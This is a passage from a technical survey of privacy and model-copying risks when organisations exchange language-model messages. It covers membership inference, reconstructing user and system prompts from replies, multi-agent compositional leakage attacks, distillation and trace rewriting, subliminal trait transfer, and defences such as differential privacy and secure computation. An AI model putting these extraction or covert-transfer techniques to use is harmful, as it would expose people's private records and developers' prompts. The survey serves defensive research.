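Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a defence called ensemble prompting. The service asks its model the same question several times with different examples, collects the most common words from the answers, and has the model write a final answer from those words. Each private record appears in only one prompt, so it has less influence on the final answer. The table shows the percentage of members that the answers-only attack found with Gemma 2B at a 1% false positive rate, when the attacker had exact copies of the documents.

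| Dataset | No defence | Two prompts | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 24.1 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| SQuADShifts | 10.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| SQuAD | 10.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The researchers report that the defence reduced the true positive rate by up to a factor of five in most cases. However, using two prompts gave no protection on NewsQA, and with five prompts the rate was still above guessing on all three datasets. Their Pythia results are harder to interpret because the published figures for two datasets are identical, probably because of a copying error. With five prompts, the defence takes six model calls per question instead of one.

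Membership inference can also work with very short answers. *DCMI* (2025) describes an attack on retrieval systems that uses only yes-or-no replies, comparing the reply to a question with the reply to a slightly altered version.

### Reconstructing a prompt from the reply

A reply also carries information about the prompt that produced it, which may include a patient's description or a party's private instructions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to recover prompts from output text, with full access to the weights of the model that wrote it. The researchers trained a network to convert a reply into a form from which the same model could regenerate the prompt.

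This method recovered an average of 10.4% of user prompts exactly across eight datasets, using a single reply from Llama 2 7B for each prompt. Word overlap with the original prompts, measured by F1, was 65.9%. The method also reconstructed system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, from eight replies each. Only 0.4% of these reconstructions were exact, but a GPT-4o judge gave them an average score of 94.2 out of 100.

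Access to the weights helped more with recovering a prompt's exact words than its gist. An earlier method that used only the text of the replies recovered 4.0% of the user prompts exactly, with an F1 of 60.2%. Both methods were trained on prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts, which made the task easier. On prompts from a different source, with four other models, the newer method recovered 0.8–6.3% exactly.

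*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reconstructing a prompt from one reply, without access to the model's weights or probabilities. The method uses text generated by the target model to train a second model that predicts text backwards, from reply to prompt. The paper reports better scores than earlier methods on measures of token matching. But the method looks for any prompt that would produce a similar reply, and there may be several. A reconstructed medical question could therefore contain a plausible drug or dose that the original never mentioned.

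Recovering an input exactly is much easier when the attacker can see the model's probabilities for possible next tokens. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested this on random inputs of up to ten tokens, using a very small model whose weights they had. They recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly from the full set of scores behind the probabilities for one output token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of output text alone.

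Sharing even a few token scores makes a model's input easier to recover. For inputs of at most three tokens, the researchers recovered 14.8% from 25 tokens of text alone, 43.8% when they also had the top score at each step, and 85.7% with the top five. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports a similar benefit from using probabilities over several steps, with exact recovery rising from 17% to 60% in one case. A party that wants to share its confidence should therefore send one overall score and keep the token-by-token scores private.

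Longer inputs are much harder to recover. When Skapars and colleagues tried inputs of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details, they recovered no input completely and less than 1% of the private tokens. Some replies contain too little information for any method to recover the prompt. Ye and colleagues point out that "3−1" and "1+1" both produce "2". Likewise, the specialist's "appropriate now" could answer thousands of questions. The main risk from ordinary text is that a detailed reply reveals the gist of a prompt, which may be enough to expose a diagnosis.

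### Harmless replies that identify a person together

Compositional leakage occurs when a recipient learns a hidden fact by combining replies that each reveal little. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes it from inference, where one response is enough to deduce the fact.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied this problem experimentally in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one example, one agent has a table linking customer numbers to names, and another has a table linking the same numbers to purchases. Neither table alone reveals anything about a named person's health, but together they show that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. A third agent has John's insurance claims, which show no diagnosed heart condition, so a recipient might conclude that he is privately checking for one.

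The researchers created 119 scenarios of this kind. In each, an attacker running Qwen3-32B questioned several agents in turn and tried to infer a sensitive fact. To see whether a defence would block useful work, the researchers paired these attacks with harmless requests that also required facts from several agents. They gave the attacker a correct plan for what to ask, so the results approximate the most it could learn rather than how often an attack would succeed in practice.

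In the simplest defence, each agent reasoned step by step about its own data before replying. Other versions added a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions. In the "theory of mind" defence, an agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. Two further defences used voting. In self-voting, one agent judged the request several times and refused if it decided to do so even once. In the collaborative defence, the agents shared their histories of questions and replies, and a single vote to refuse blocked the reply.

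In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive requests blocked, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
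| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative defence | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Theory of mind blocked far more attacks than simple reasoning, but harmless success fell by 11.8 points with Qwen and 13.0 with Gemini. The collaborative defence blocked nearly as many attacks without that loss. GPT-5 did about as well with only the list and the past questions, so a stronger model may need less help from its peers. With so few scenarios, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

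The best result of any defence on matched pairs was 61.8%, for Gemini with the collaborative defence. In nearly four pairs out of ten, it failed to block the attack, failed to complete the harmless request, or both. *PrivAct* (2026) later trained agents to protect private information and beat the step-by-step baseline on the same scenarios, but a party that rents its model may be unable to train it this way.

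The collaborative defence also creates a privacy risk that the benchmark does not measure, because separate organisations would have to show one another their questions and replies. The specialist might then see an insurance decision that previously went only to the clinic. If an agent refuses only when a sensitive record exists, its refusal also reveals that the record exists.

### Why no party can judge its message alone

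Suppose a shop gives each of its 1,000 customers a random number, and one customer buys a blood pressure monitor. A recipient with only the list of names and numbers, or only the list of numbers and purchases, gives John a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the buyer. A recipient with both lists knows for certain who the buyer is. Each list alone provides zero bits about who bought the monitor, but together they provide log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits.

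Limits on individual messages do not limit what the messages reveal together. In related work, *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a chain of agents that reuse one another's outputs can leak much more information than the limit set for each agent, even when every agent stays below that limit.

A sender can't judge what a message discloses without knowing what the recipient already has. This is why the inequality for Alice and Bob measured disclosure given Bob's own record. A clinic rarely knows everything in an insurer's files, and knows even less about the replies the insurer receives from others. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes cases in which every step is lawful and necessary for the harm, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting where it belonged. In the hardest cases, no company has all the pieces at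 any one time, so none can see the harm by reviewing its own actions.

The sender also may not know where a message will go next. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents, none of them malicious. The rate at which private values appeared anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across the arrangements, but the rate at which they reached agents added by the larger arrangements rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. Counting private values in the text would have missed this change almost entirely. In the knee example, the clinic might approve a description for the insurer without considering that the specialist will also read it.

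Repeated rounds give a recipient more messages to combine and more chances to choose revealing questions. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) notes that an observer can compare an assistant's outputs over time and find patterns that no single response shows. Weak evidence can also add up quickly. Suppose a recipient initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a record is in a clinic's files, and each reply is 1.5 times as likely if the record is there than if it is not. One reply raises the probability to 1.5%. Ten independent replies multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to 37%.

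When Hu and colleagues pooled the scores of all the passages from one work, the average true positive rate rose from 25.0% for single passages to 67.9% for whole books, and from 18.3% to 61.9% for papers. *E-MIA* (2026) similarly combines the answers to many ordinary-looking questions about one document to attack retrieval systems.

Real replies often overlap, so a tenth message usually adds less information than the calculation suggests, and leakage in the *Loose Lips* conversations peaked early. But a recipient that keeps its messages still has the information in them, and new questions can expose new facts. Formal privacy methods, covered in a later section, track the accumulated privacy loss across rounds.

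Auditors should therefore extend the single-message audit described earlier to all the messages one recipient has received, combined with the records it already had. Repeating the audit after one, ten and fifty exchanges shows how quickly private facts can be inferred, and auditing two recipients' messages together shows what they could learn by working together.

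## What the text gives away about the model

A party's messages can also be used to copy its model, even if it never sends the weights. A partner that stores each question with its reply has the pairs it needs for distillation. In FedCT and FedCoFiT, the parties agree to train on one another's answers, but a partner can do the same without permission. A party that rents a standard model has little of its own to lose, but a specialist network that has fine-tuned a model on years of cases has more at stake, because a partner with a good copy no longer needs to consult it.

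### Why reasoning text teaches more than answers

In fine-tuning, a student model learns to predict every token of the text it trains on. A full trace for the earlier treasure chest problem teaches the student to find the number of rubies, then the emeralds, then the total, and it can reuse those steps on other problems, whereas the answer alone teaches it only that 595 follows the question.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on another model's outputs and tested it on the GSM8K word problems. The student scored 74.9% after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. Part of the gap is probably because training on answers alone also teaches the student to answer without working through the problem.

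Withholding the reasoning does not prevent copying. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) studied a commercial model that shows users only answers and short summaries. Training a student model directly on these helped little and often made it worse. But when the researchers first filled in plausible reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 42.1% to 52.4% on a mathematics test.

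The same student reached 59.6% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model about as strong as the commercial one. Someone who wants general reasoning skills may therefore have no reason to copy a partner's model. The researchers expect their method to help most when the target is much better than any model the copier already has, which could be the case for a model fine-tuned on private records.

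The amount of text also matters, because studies in this area typically train on 10,000 or more examples. A partner that exchanges 20 cases per working day collects about 5,000 a year, but one that can send any question could collect 10,000 in days. Copying one narrow skill might take fewer examples, so a party with a valuable specialist model has good reason to limit both the number and the subject of its partners' questions.

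Distillation is already a source of commercial and political dispute. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic accused several competitors in February 2026 of collecting its models' output on a large scale for training. In September, several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The state-run Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents described increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on American output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

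### Making traces harder to learn from

Ma and colleagues propose a defence called trace rewriting, in which one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution before anyone else sees it. The rewriter must keep the final answer correct while making the steps less useful for training. They used a language model to generate instructions for the rewriter and kept the one that most reduced the accuracy of several test student models. That instruction was to use dense, technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

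The largest effect was on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. With another student, Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers varied the size of the two models.

| Parameters of the solver | Parameters of the rewriter | Solver's accuracy before and after rewriting | Student's accuracy with original traces | Student's accuracy with rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7% | 8.6% |
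| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

A party that can run only a 7-billion-parameter rewriter should expect the weaker effect in the third row. Accuracy is higher in the first row because the large rewriter corrected the small solver's mistakes. Telling the solver to write obscurely from the start gave almost no protection.

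A copier might try to undo the rewriting. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces before training a student on them, the student did even worse. But they used a paraphrasing tool from 2021, and a current language model might restore the clear steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that a copier could also ignore the traces and work from the answers.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui et al., 2025) proposes a gentler method called PART. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it.

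The first change targets the tokens that affect training most. If a student gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible next tokens, and gives p to the one that actually follows, the squared size of the correction to its raw scores is

p₁² + p₂² + … + 1 − 2p.

With only two options, the result is 0.02 if the student gave the right one a probability of 0.9, and 1.62, or 81 times as large, if it gave the right one 0.1. Students tend to give "Hmm" and "Wait" low probabilities, so these words produce large corrections even though they contain little information about the problem. The second change relies on a difference between reading and writing: a reader can follow a conclusion stated before its proof, but a model that learns to write in that order has to state results before working them out.

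PART reduced the students' average scores on four benchmarks by about 6 to 12 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter student fell from 54.17% to 46.88%, or about two problems out of 30. Ding and colleagues describe this as a 13.5% reduction, measured relative to the original score. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can do the rewriting with about 4% extra computation. But PART only slows copying, because the 32-billion-parameter student still averaged 63.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 69.8% with the original traces.

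A party can also try to detect copying afterwards. Ma and colleagues planted a meaningless association, "x137 = 666", in a tenth of the traces and later gave suspected copies the first half to complete. With twenty questions, they identified at least 99% of the copies in their tests, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. This evidence could help enforce a contract, but the planted text also reaches honest partners, whose models may treat it as part of the argument.

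### Whether an altered trace still helps a partner

A defence is of little use to a collaboration if it also stops honest partners from using the reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested trace rewriting for this problem by checking the accuracy of the final answers and having a language model grade 150 traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The average grade fell from 4.01 to 3.83 out of 5. The drop is surprisingly small for text meant to be hard for non-specialists, and a model's grades may not match a clinician's.

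Ding and colleagues found that PART kept 91% of the passages in the original traces, allowing for small differences in wording, while summaries kept 18%. They also collected 31 questionnaires from people who compared pairs of traces. Most found PART's versions about as informative as the originals and more informative than the summaries.

Neither study tested whether a partner's model solves more problems when given the altered traces. PART might even help such a model, because it puts intermediate results earlier, and those results accounted for about half of the useful help in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But removing "Wait" may hide where the sender was unsure. Dense technical language could be a greater obstacle, especially for a small model.

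An operator can settle this by running the partner's model on the same cases with no trace, with the original trace and with the altered trace. If the altered trace loses most of the original's benefit, the party might as well send a short summary, which uses fewer tokens and usually discloses less of its records.

### Traits that pass on unintentionally

Training on a partner's text can also cause problems for the party doing the training. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data, even though the data seem unrelated to that trait. A model that only reads a partner's message in its prompt keeps the same weights, so the message cannot give it a lasting trait in this way.

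In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea that one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat". According to *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found that traits could pass through computer code and reasoning traces.

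In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains adapters made of two thin grids of numbers. An adapter's rank is the width of those grids. They found that traits transferred best at middling ranks, only a little at very low or high ranks, and not at all when they trained all the model's weights.

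The effect also depended on the prompt. One student was trained to continue numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and low-rank adapters need a higher one. When the researchers tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. With about 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also produced strong transfer.

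That result refutes the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA. It doesn't affect the evidence that subliminal learning depends on the prompt, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training. They also chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical party would see.

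### Transfer between different models

Separate organisations often use different models, which should reduce the risk. Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, reporting no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that when teacher and student match, the effect is stronger in Qwen than in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

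More recent evidence shows that transfer can occur without a shared starting point, though it is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% met it, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

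Preferences passed between different models more consistently when student models learned from a teacher model's next-token probabilities instead of its text. With probabilities, a preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is another reason for parties to keep their next-token probabilities private.

Ordinary prose may also be riskier than numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered open-ended requests. The preference passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT even after researchers filtered out direct references to it. In follow-up work, Conmy (2026) and Casademunt and colleagues (2026) attribute this transfer to faint traces of meaning in the text, which people and language models can often find by reading it. Feng and colleagues report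 results consistent with that explanation.

A trait can even pass through text that no biased model wrote. In a method called logit-linear selection, a biased model only helps choose which existing examples the student trains on. In principle, an aggregator that selects answers for all the models to learn from could pass on a preference in the same way.

FedCoFiT's parties train adapters and, in the published experiments, all start from the same base model. Both features favour subliminal transfer. Its 500 public prompts work against transfer, because they provide far fewer examples than these studies used. No experiment here tests how much FedCoFiT's method of choosing typical answers would weaken one party's trait.

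Most of the evidence concerns simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or country. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that earlier studies also transferred attitudes towards political figures and harmful behaviour. Whether a tendency to refuse claims could pass from an insurer's model to a clinic's through unrelated text remains untested.

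One paper offers a way to check a dataset before training on it. The method searches for the system prompt that makes the data most probable, then has the model put that prompt into plain words. On number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Those tests ran the method on the same model as the teacher, but it also found hidden traits in examples that a different model had helped to select.

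A simpler check is to train one copy of the model on the partner's text and another on neutral text, then compare their answers. Feng and colleagues recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, because many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in other answers. A clinic could ask both copies to choose between treatments, then have them draft replies to ordinary patient letters and check whether the replies favour the same treatment.

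## Limiting what the messages disclose

The simplest way for a party to disclose less is to send less. If the specialist network sends only its recommendation, it reveals at most 1.6 bits about its files, however much its model wrote beforehand. Ordinary code can enforce that limit by rejecting any reply that isn't on the agreed list. However, the clinic can't check a recommendation that arrives without its reasoning.

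A reason code chosen from a short list provides some of the information a justification would. Suppose the insurer answers "covered" or "not covered" and adds one of eight agreed codes, such as "session limit reached" or "no matching rule". The clinic can then tell a missing entry from an exclusion, and the reply carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This limit applies to each reply separately, so a series of replies can disclose more.

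Parties that exchange text for training can also start with short messages. In *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on answers and reasoning from Llama 3 70B. The reasoning helped on some sets of questions, but long, detailed reasoning was not consistently better than brief or summarised versions.

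### Asking general questions

A question is harder to shorten than a reply, because the asker usually has to describe its problem. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local vs. External*, propose GTKA, which replaces a sensitive question with general ones. A small model on the asker's premises writes nine sub-questions, and an outside model answers them. The small model then combines those answers with the original question, which never leaves the premises. In one example, a researcher asks how the Wnt signalling pathway works in cartilage cells. One sub-question is how proteins that can't bind to DNA usually influence gene expression. The sub-questions shown do not name the pathway or the cell type.

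The researchers trained two copies of the small model against each other. One copy wrote four sets of sub-questions for each original, and the other tried to reconstruct the original from each set. Each set received the score

reward = ⅔ × answer quality − ⅓ × similarity of the reconstruction to the original,

and the copy that wrote the questions learned to prefer the best set to the worst.

The table reports answer quality as ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the generated answer. The last two columns show how often an attacker who read the outgoing text picked the document behind the question as its first choice from a list.

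| Questions and models | Local model alone | GTKA | Outside model with the full question | Source found, GTKA | Source found, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen 3B and Qwen-Turbo | 12.6 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| Biomedical, Llama 8B and GPT-4o mini | 11.6 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| Legal, Qwen 3B and Qwen-Turbo | 28.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Legal, Llama 8B and GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 22.6% | 23.2% |

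GTKA obtained about half of the benefit of sending the full question (44–58%). Its privacy advantage over the best earlier method is much smaller, less than one percentage point in every row. The paper doesn't give the length of the attacker's list, but the ranking scores in the first row are possible only with at least 16 candidates, so guessing would succeed at most 6% of the time. The sub-questions therefore still revealed a good deal. Three human experts found the source 21.7% of the time, slightly more often than the automatic attacker.

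A party can get much of this result by prompting alone. When the researchers only prompted the small model to write general questions, answer quality in the first row's setting was 15.7, and the source was among the attacker's top three 38.5% of the time. Training changed these figures to 16.4 and 36.1%.

A general question works when the partner can answer it from general knowledge. The clinic could ask the specialist network what its guidance requires before conservative management of a knee, then check the patient's file against the reply in-house. The question would disclose nothing about the patient beyond the topic. The clinic can't use this approach to find out whether a particular member has coverage, because the insurer has to know which member it is.

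### Filtering and rewriting the reasoning

When the recipient needs the reasoning itself, the sender can filter it first. Ahrend and colleagues found that the best scanner depends on which model wrote the text. For text from DeepSeek-R1, the best scanner was a set of simple pattern rules, which scored only 0.637 out of 1.

A cheaper language model can be a much worse judge. The small model o4-mini found 49% of the leaked identifiers, compared with 85% for Claude Opus. If the misses are independent, even a judge that finds 85% has only about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of catching every identifier in a text that repeats ten. Private facts that contain no identifier would also get through.

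Building a new message from permitted facts is safer than deleting forbidden ones from a draft. A second model reads the reasoning and fills in a form with fields such as the treatment, the number of weeks of symptoms and a reason code. Ordinary code then checks that each value has the right type and range. Information without a field is left out, so the protection depends on how strict the form is, and a free-text field such as "other remarks" would remove most of it.

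Using the form takes another model call and loses any useful observation that its designers didn't foresee. Rewriting the reasoning to hinder copying can't replace the form, because that rewriting is meant to preserve the reasoning's content, including any private facts.

### Hiding the question among decoys

An asker that can't make its question general can mix it with invented ones. Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, describe a system that does this for many users of one outside model. It divides each prompt into a generic instruction and private details. In a request for career suggestions for someone who works in cybersecurity, only the field of work is private. The exchange has four steps:

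1. The user encrypts the private details so that only the model's provider can read them, adds plausible alternatives for each, and sends everything to an intermediary.
2. The intermediary groups prompts that have equivalent instructions. It builds decoys from the alternatives and uses a small model to discard unlikely combinations.
3. The provider receives the real and invented prompts in random order and answers them all, without learning who asked.
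4. The provider masks each answer by adding random-looking numbers, which it computes from a seed in the user's encrypted message. The intermediary passes the answers back, and only the user can remove the mask.

The decoys barely affect accuracy, because the model still receives the real question. On business questions from MMLU, GPT-4o scored 0.900 with decoys and 0.899 without. When users first simplified their prompts, which makes grouping easier, the score fell to 0.848.

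Decoys work only if they are plausible. A classifier used to separate real prompts from decoys scored around 80% when the decoys were random combinations. When the decoys had passed the small model's check, it scored at most 58% or 63%, depending on the size of that model.

The guarantee covers only the details that the user marked as private, and hides each only among the alternatives on the list. The instruction stays visible. The scheme also assumes that the intermediary and the provider don't collude, since together they could link a user to the private details. Mai and colleagues outline an extension with several intermediaries, all of which would have to collude with the provider to make that link.

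Answering decoys costs money, and sharing them between users cut the bill by up to 5.6 times. That figure compares shared decoys with separate ones, so it doesn't mean that the scheme is cheaper than asking without protection. The saving also depends on the number of users. If *B* queries are spread evenly over *T* kinds of instruction, the cost per query falls to roughly

(T/B) × (1 − e^(−B/T))

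of the cost without sharing. With 1,000 kinds of instruction, 10,000 queries bring the cost down to 10%, but ten queries leave it at 99.5%. A public chatbot has enough traffic for this to work. A group of ten hospitals probably doesn't, unless their questions are very repetitive.

When the parties hold private records, decoys that protect the asker also make the responder disclose more. A clinic could hide which treatment a patient needs by asking whether the patient's plan covers physiotherapy, injections, surgery and a brace, but the insurer would then reveal four facts about the plan instead of one. If the clinic asks about that patient again, it should reuse the same decoys, because otherwise the real treatment would be the only option to appear every time.

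### Adding noise to a label

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the output would be almost equally likely with or without any given record. In local differential privacy, each party adds the randomness before it sends anything, so it doesn't need to trust the aggregator. The inequality must hold for any two inputs the party might have.

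Randomised response does this for a label. Suppose a party's model picks one of four answers. The party reports that answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 3) and each of the other three with probability 1/(e^ε + 3). The first probability is e^ε times the second, so the procedure meets the definition.

| ε | Chance of reporting the true answer | Chance of reporting each other answer | Most that one report can multiply the odds |
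|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.043 | 20 |

The last column shows the limit on what a recipient can infer, whatever other information it has. If its initial estimate was a 1% chance that a certain record was in the clinic's files, one report could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 17% at ε = 3.

The values of ε add up over repeated reports. Five rounds at ε = 3 give a total of 15, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million, so the guarantee then offers little protection. A party can avoid some of this loss by storing its first noisy report and repeating it whenever it gets the same question, because a repeat contains no new information.

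Noise also makes the vote less accurate. If three parties all have the right answer, at least two of them report it 95% of the time at ε = 3 but only 46% of the time at ε = 1. Noise does less harm in large groups because the aggregator can correct for it on average. Suppose 40% of 1,000 parties choose A. At ε = 1, about 29.5% will report A, and the aggregator can use that figure to estimate the original 40%, with a margin of error of about nine points. When only ten hospitals vote on a single case, strong local noise means the count carries little information.

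### Why noise does not protect free text

Randomised response works for a label because there are few possible answers and everyone knows them in advance. With k possible answers, the chance of reporting the true one is e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). At ε = 3, this is 87% for four answers, 17% for a hundred and 0.002% for a million. A 40-token summary has far more than a million possible wordings, so the party would almost always send a random one.

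Adding noise word by word doesn't solve the problem, because the privacy loss accumulates across the message. Forty tokens at ε = 3 each give a total ε of 120. Some methods keep the text readable by replacing words with others of similar meaning, but a synonym for "pregnant" still reveals the pregnancy.

Mai and colleagues found that adding noise to the prompt reduced accuracy. GPT-4o scored 0.90 on the business questions, but three methods that add noise lowered the score to 0.39–0.50 at ε = 1. At ε = 5, the scores were still only 0.44–0.65.

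Scores are easier to protect than text. In *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis*, Boyapati, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models estimate how well students had mastered four or five concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their system adds random noise to every score, averages the results across models and corrects for differences between the models. They report that at ε = 2 the noise increased the average error by only 0.46% across three datasets. On a set of mathematics exercises, the error rose by 8% at ε = 1 and by 21% at ε = 0.5, which made the group less accurate than the single baseline model.

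The 0.46% figure is hard to reconcile with the method. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution peaked at zero, and its average size is K/ε for K concepts. With four concepts and ε = 2, the average size is 2, twice the range of the scores. After the system clips the noisy scores to between 0 and 1, a true score of 0.5 becomes exactly 0 or 1 in 78% of cases.

The correction can't repair this, because subtracting a fixed amount from each model's scores doesn't remove random noise. The three amounts, as the paper defines them, also add up to zero, so they don't change the average. The results reported without the correction are a more plausible guide to how much privacy increases the error. At ε = 2, the error was 17% higher than without privacy on one dataset, 45% higher on another and about three times as high on the third.

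The noise also protects only the output scores. The prompt contains each student's answers and goes to all three companies. Boyapati and colleagues acknowledge that the companies can log these answers, and suggest running open models locally, sending only the features the task needs, or adding noise to the answers before sending them.

### Combining answers without revealing them

Secure computation lets parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. One common method, secret sharing, splits each number into random pieces. For example, a clinic could split a score of 7 into 31, 58 and 18, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of two partners, who learn nothing from a single piece. If all three parties do this, each can add the pieces it holds and publish the sum. Modulo 100, the three sums add up to the total of the scores,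 and no party sees another's score.

In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) apply this to whole models. Their definition of federated inference requires the question, the models and each model's own prediction to stay hidden, with only the final output revealed. Parties that send each other readable text don't meet it. Their system, FedSEI, splits the models and the question into pieces and runs the entire calculation on those pieces. Each party's secrets stay safe even if all the others collude, provided everyone follows the protocol. The system produces no result if one party drops out.

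The servers can add their pieces without communicating, but comparing two hidden numbers takes many messages back and forth, so the distance between servers greatly affects how long the computation takes. The table shows how long three servers took to classify one image with each of three models.

| Location of the servers | LeNet, a very small image model | ResNet-18, a larger one |
|---|---|---|
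| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 1.0 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 28 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 4.4 minutes | 18 minutes |

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while a language model with 8 billion is about 700 times larger and must repeat its calculation for every token. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that running large language models this way remains difficult, and suggest applying the technique at a higher level, for example to agents' decisions.

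For a group of organisations, that means each party runs its own model normally and only the labels or scores go into the secure calculation. In FedSEI's tests on one machine, averaging hidden predictions took 0.17 seconds and a majority vote took 0.42 seconds. But this arrangement hides only the replies, because every party still has to read the question.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally inspect. It is much faster, but the parties have to trust the hardware, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

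Neither method hides what parties can infer from the result. With two parties, each can subtract its own score from the total to get the other's. If a vote is unanimous, everyone knows how everyone voted. If a fourth party joins and the group repeats the same calculation, the change in the total is the newcomer's score. Seo and colleagues warn that payments based on each model's contribution can also gradually reveal what that model is good at.

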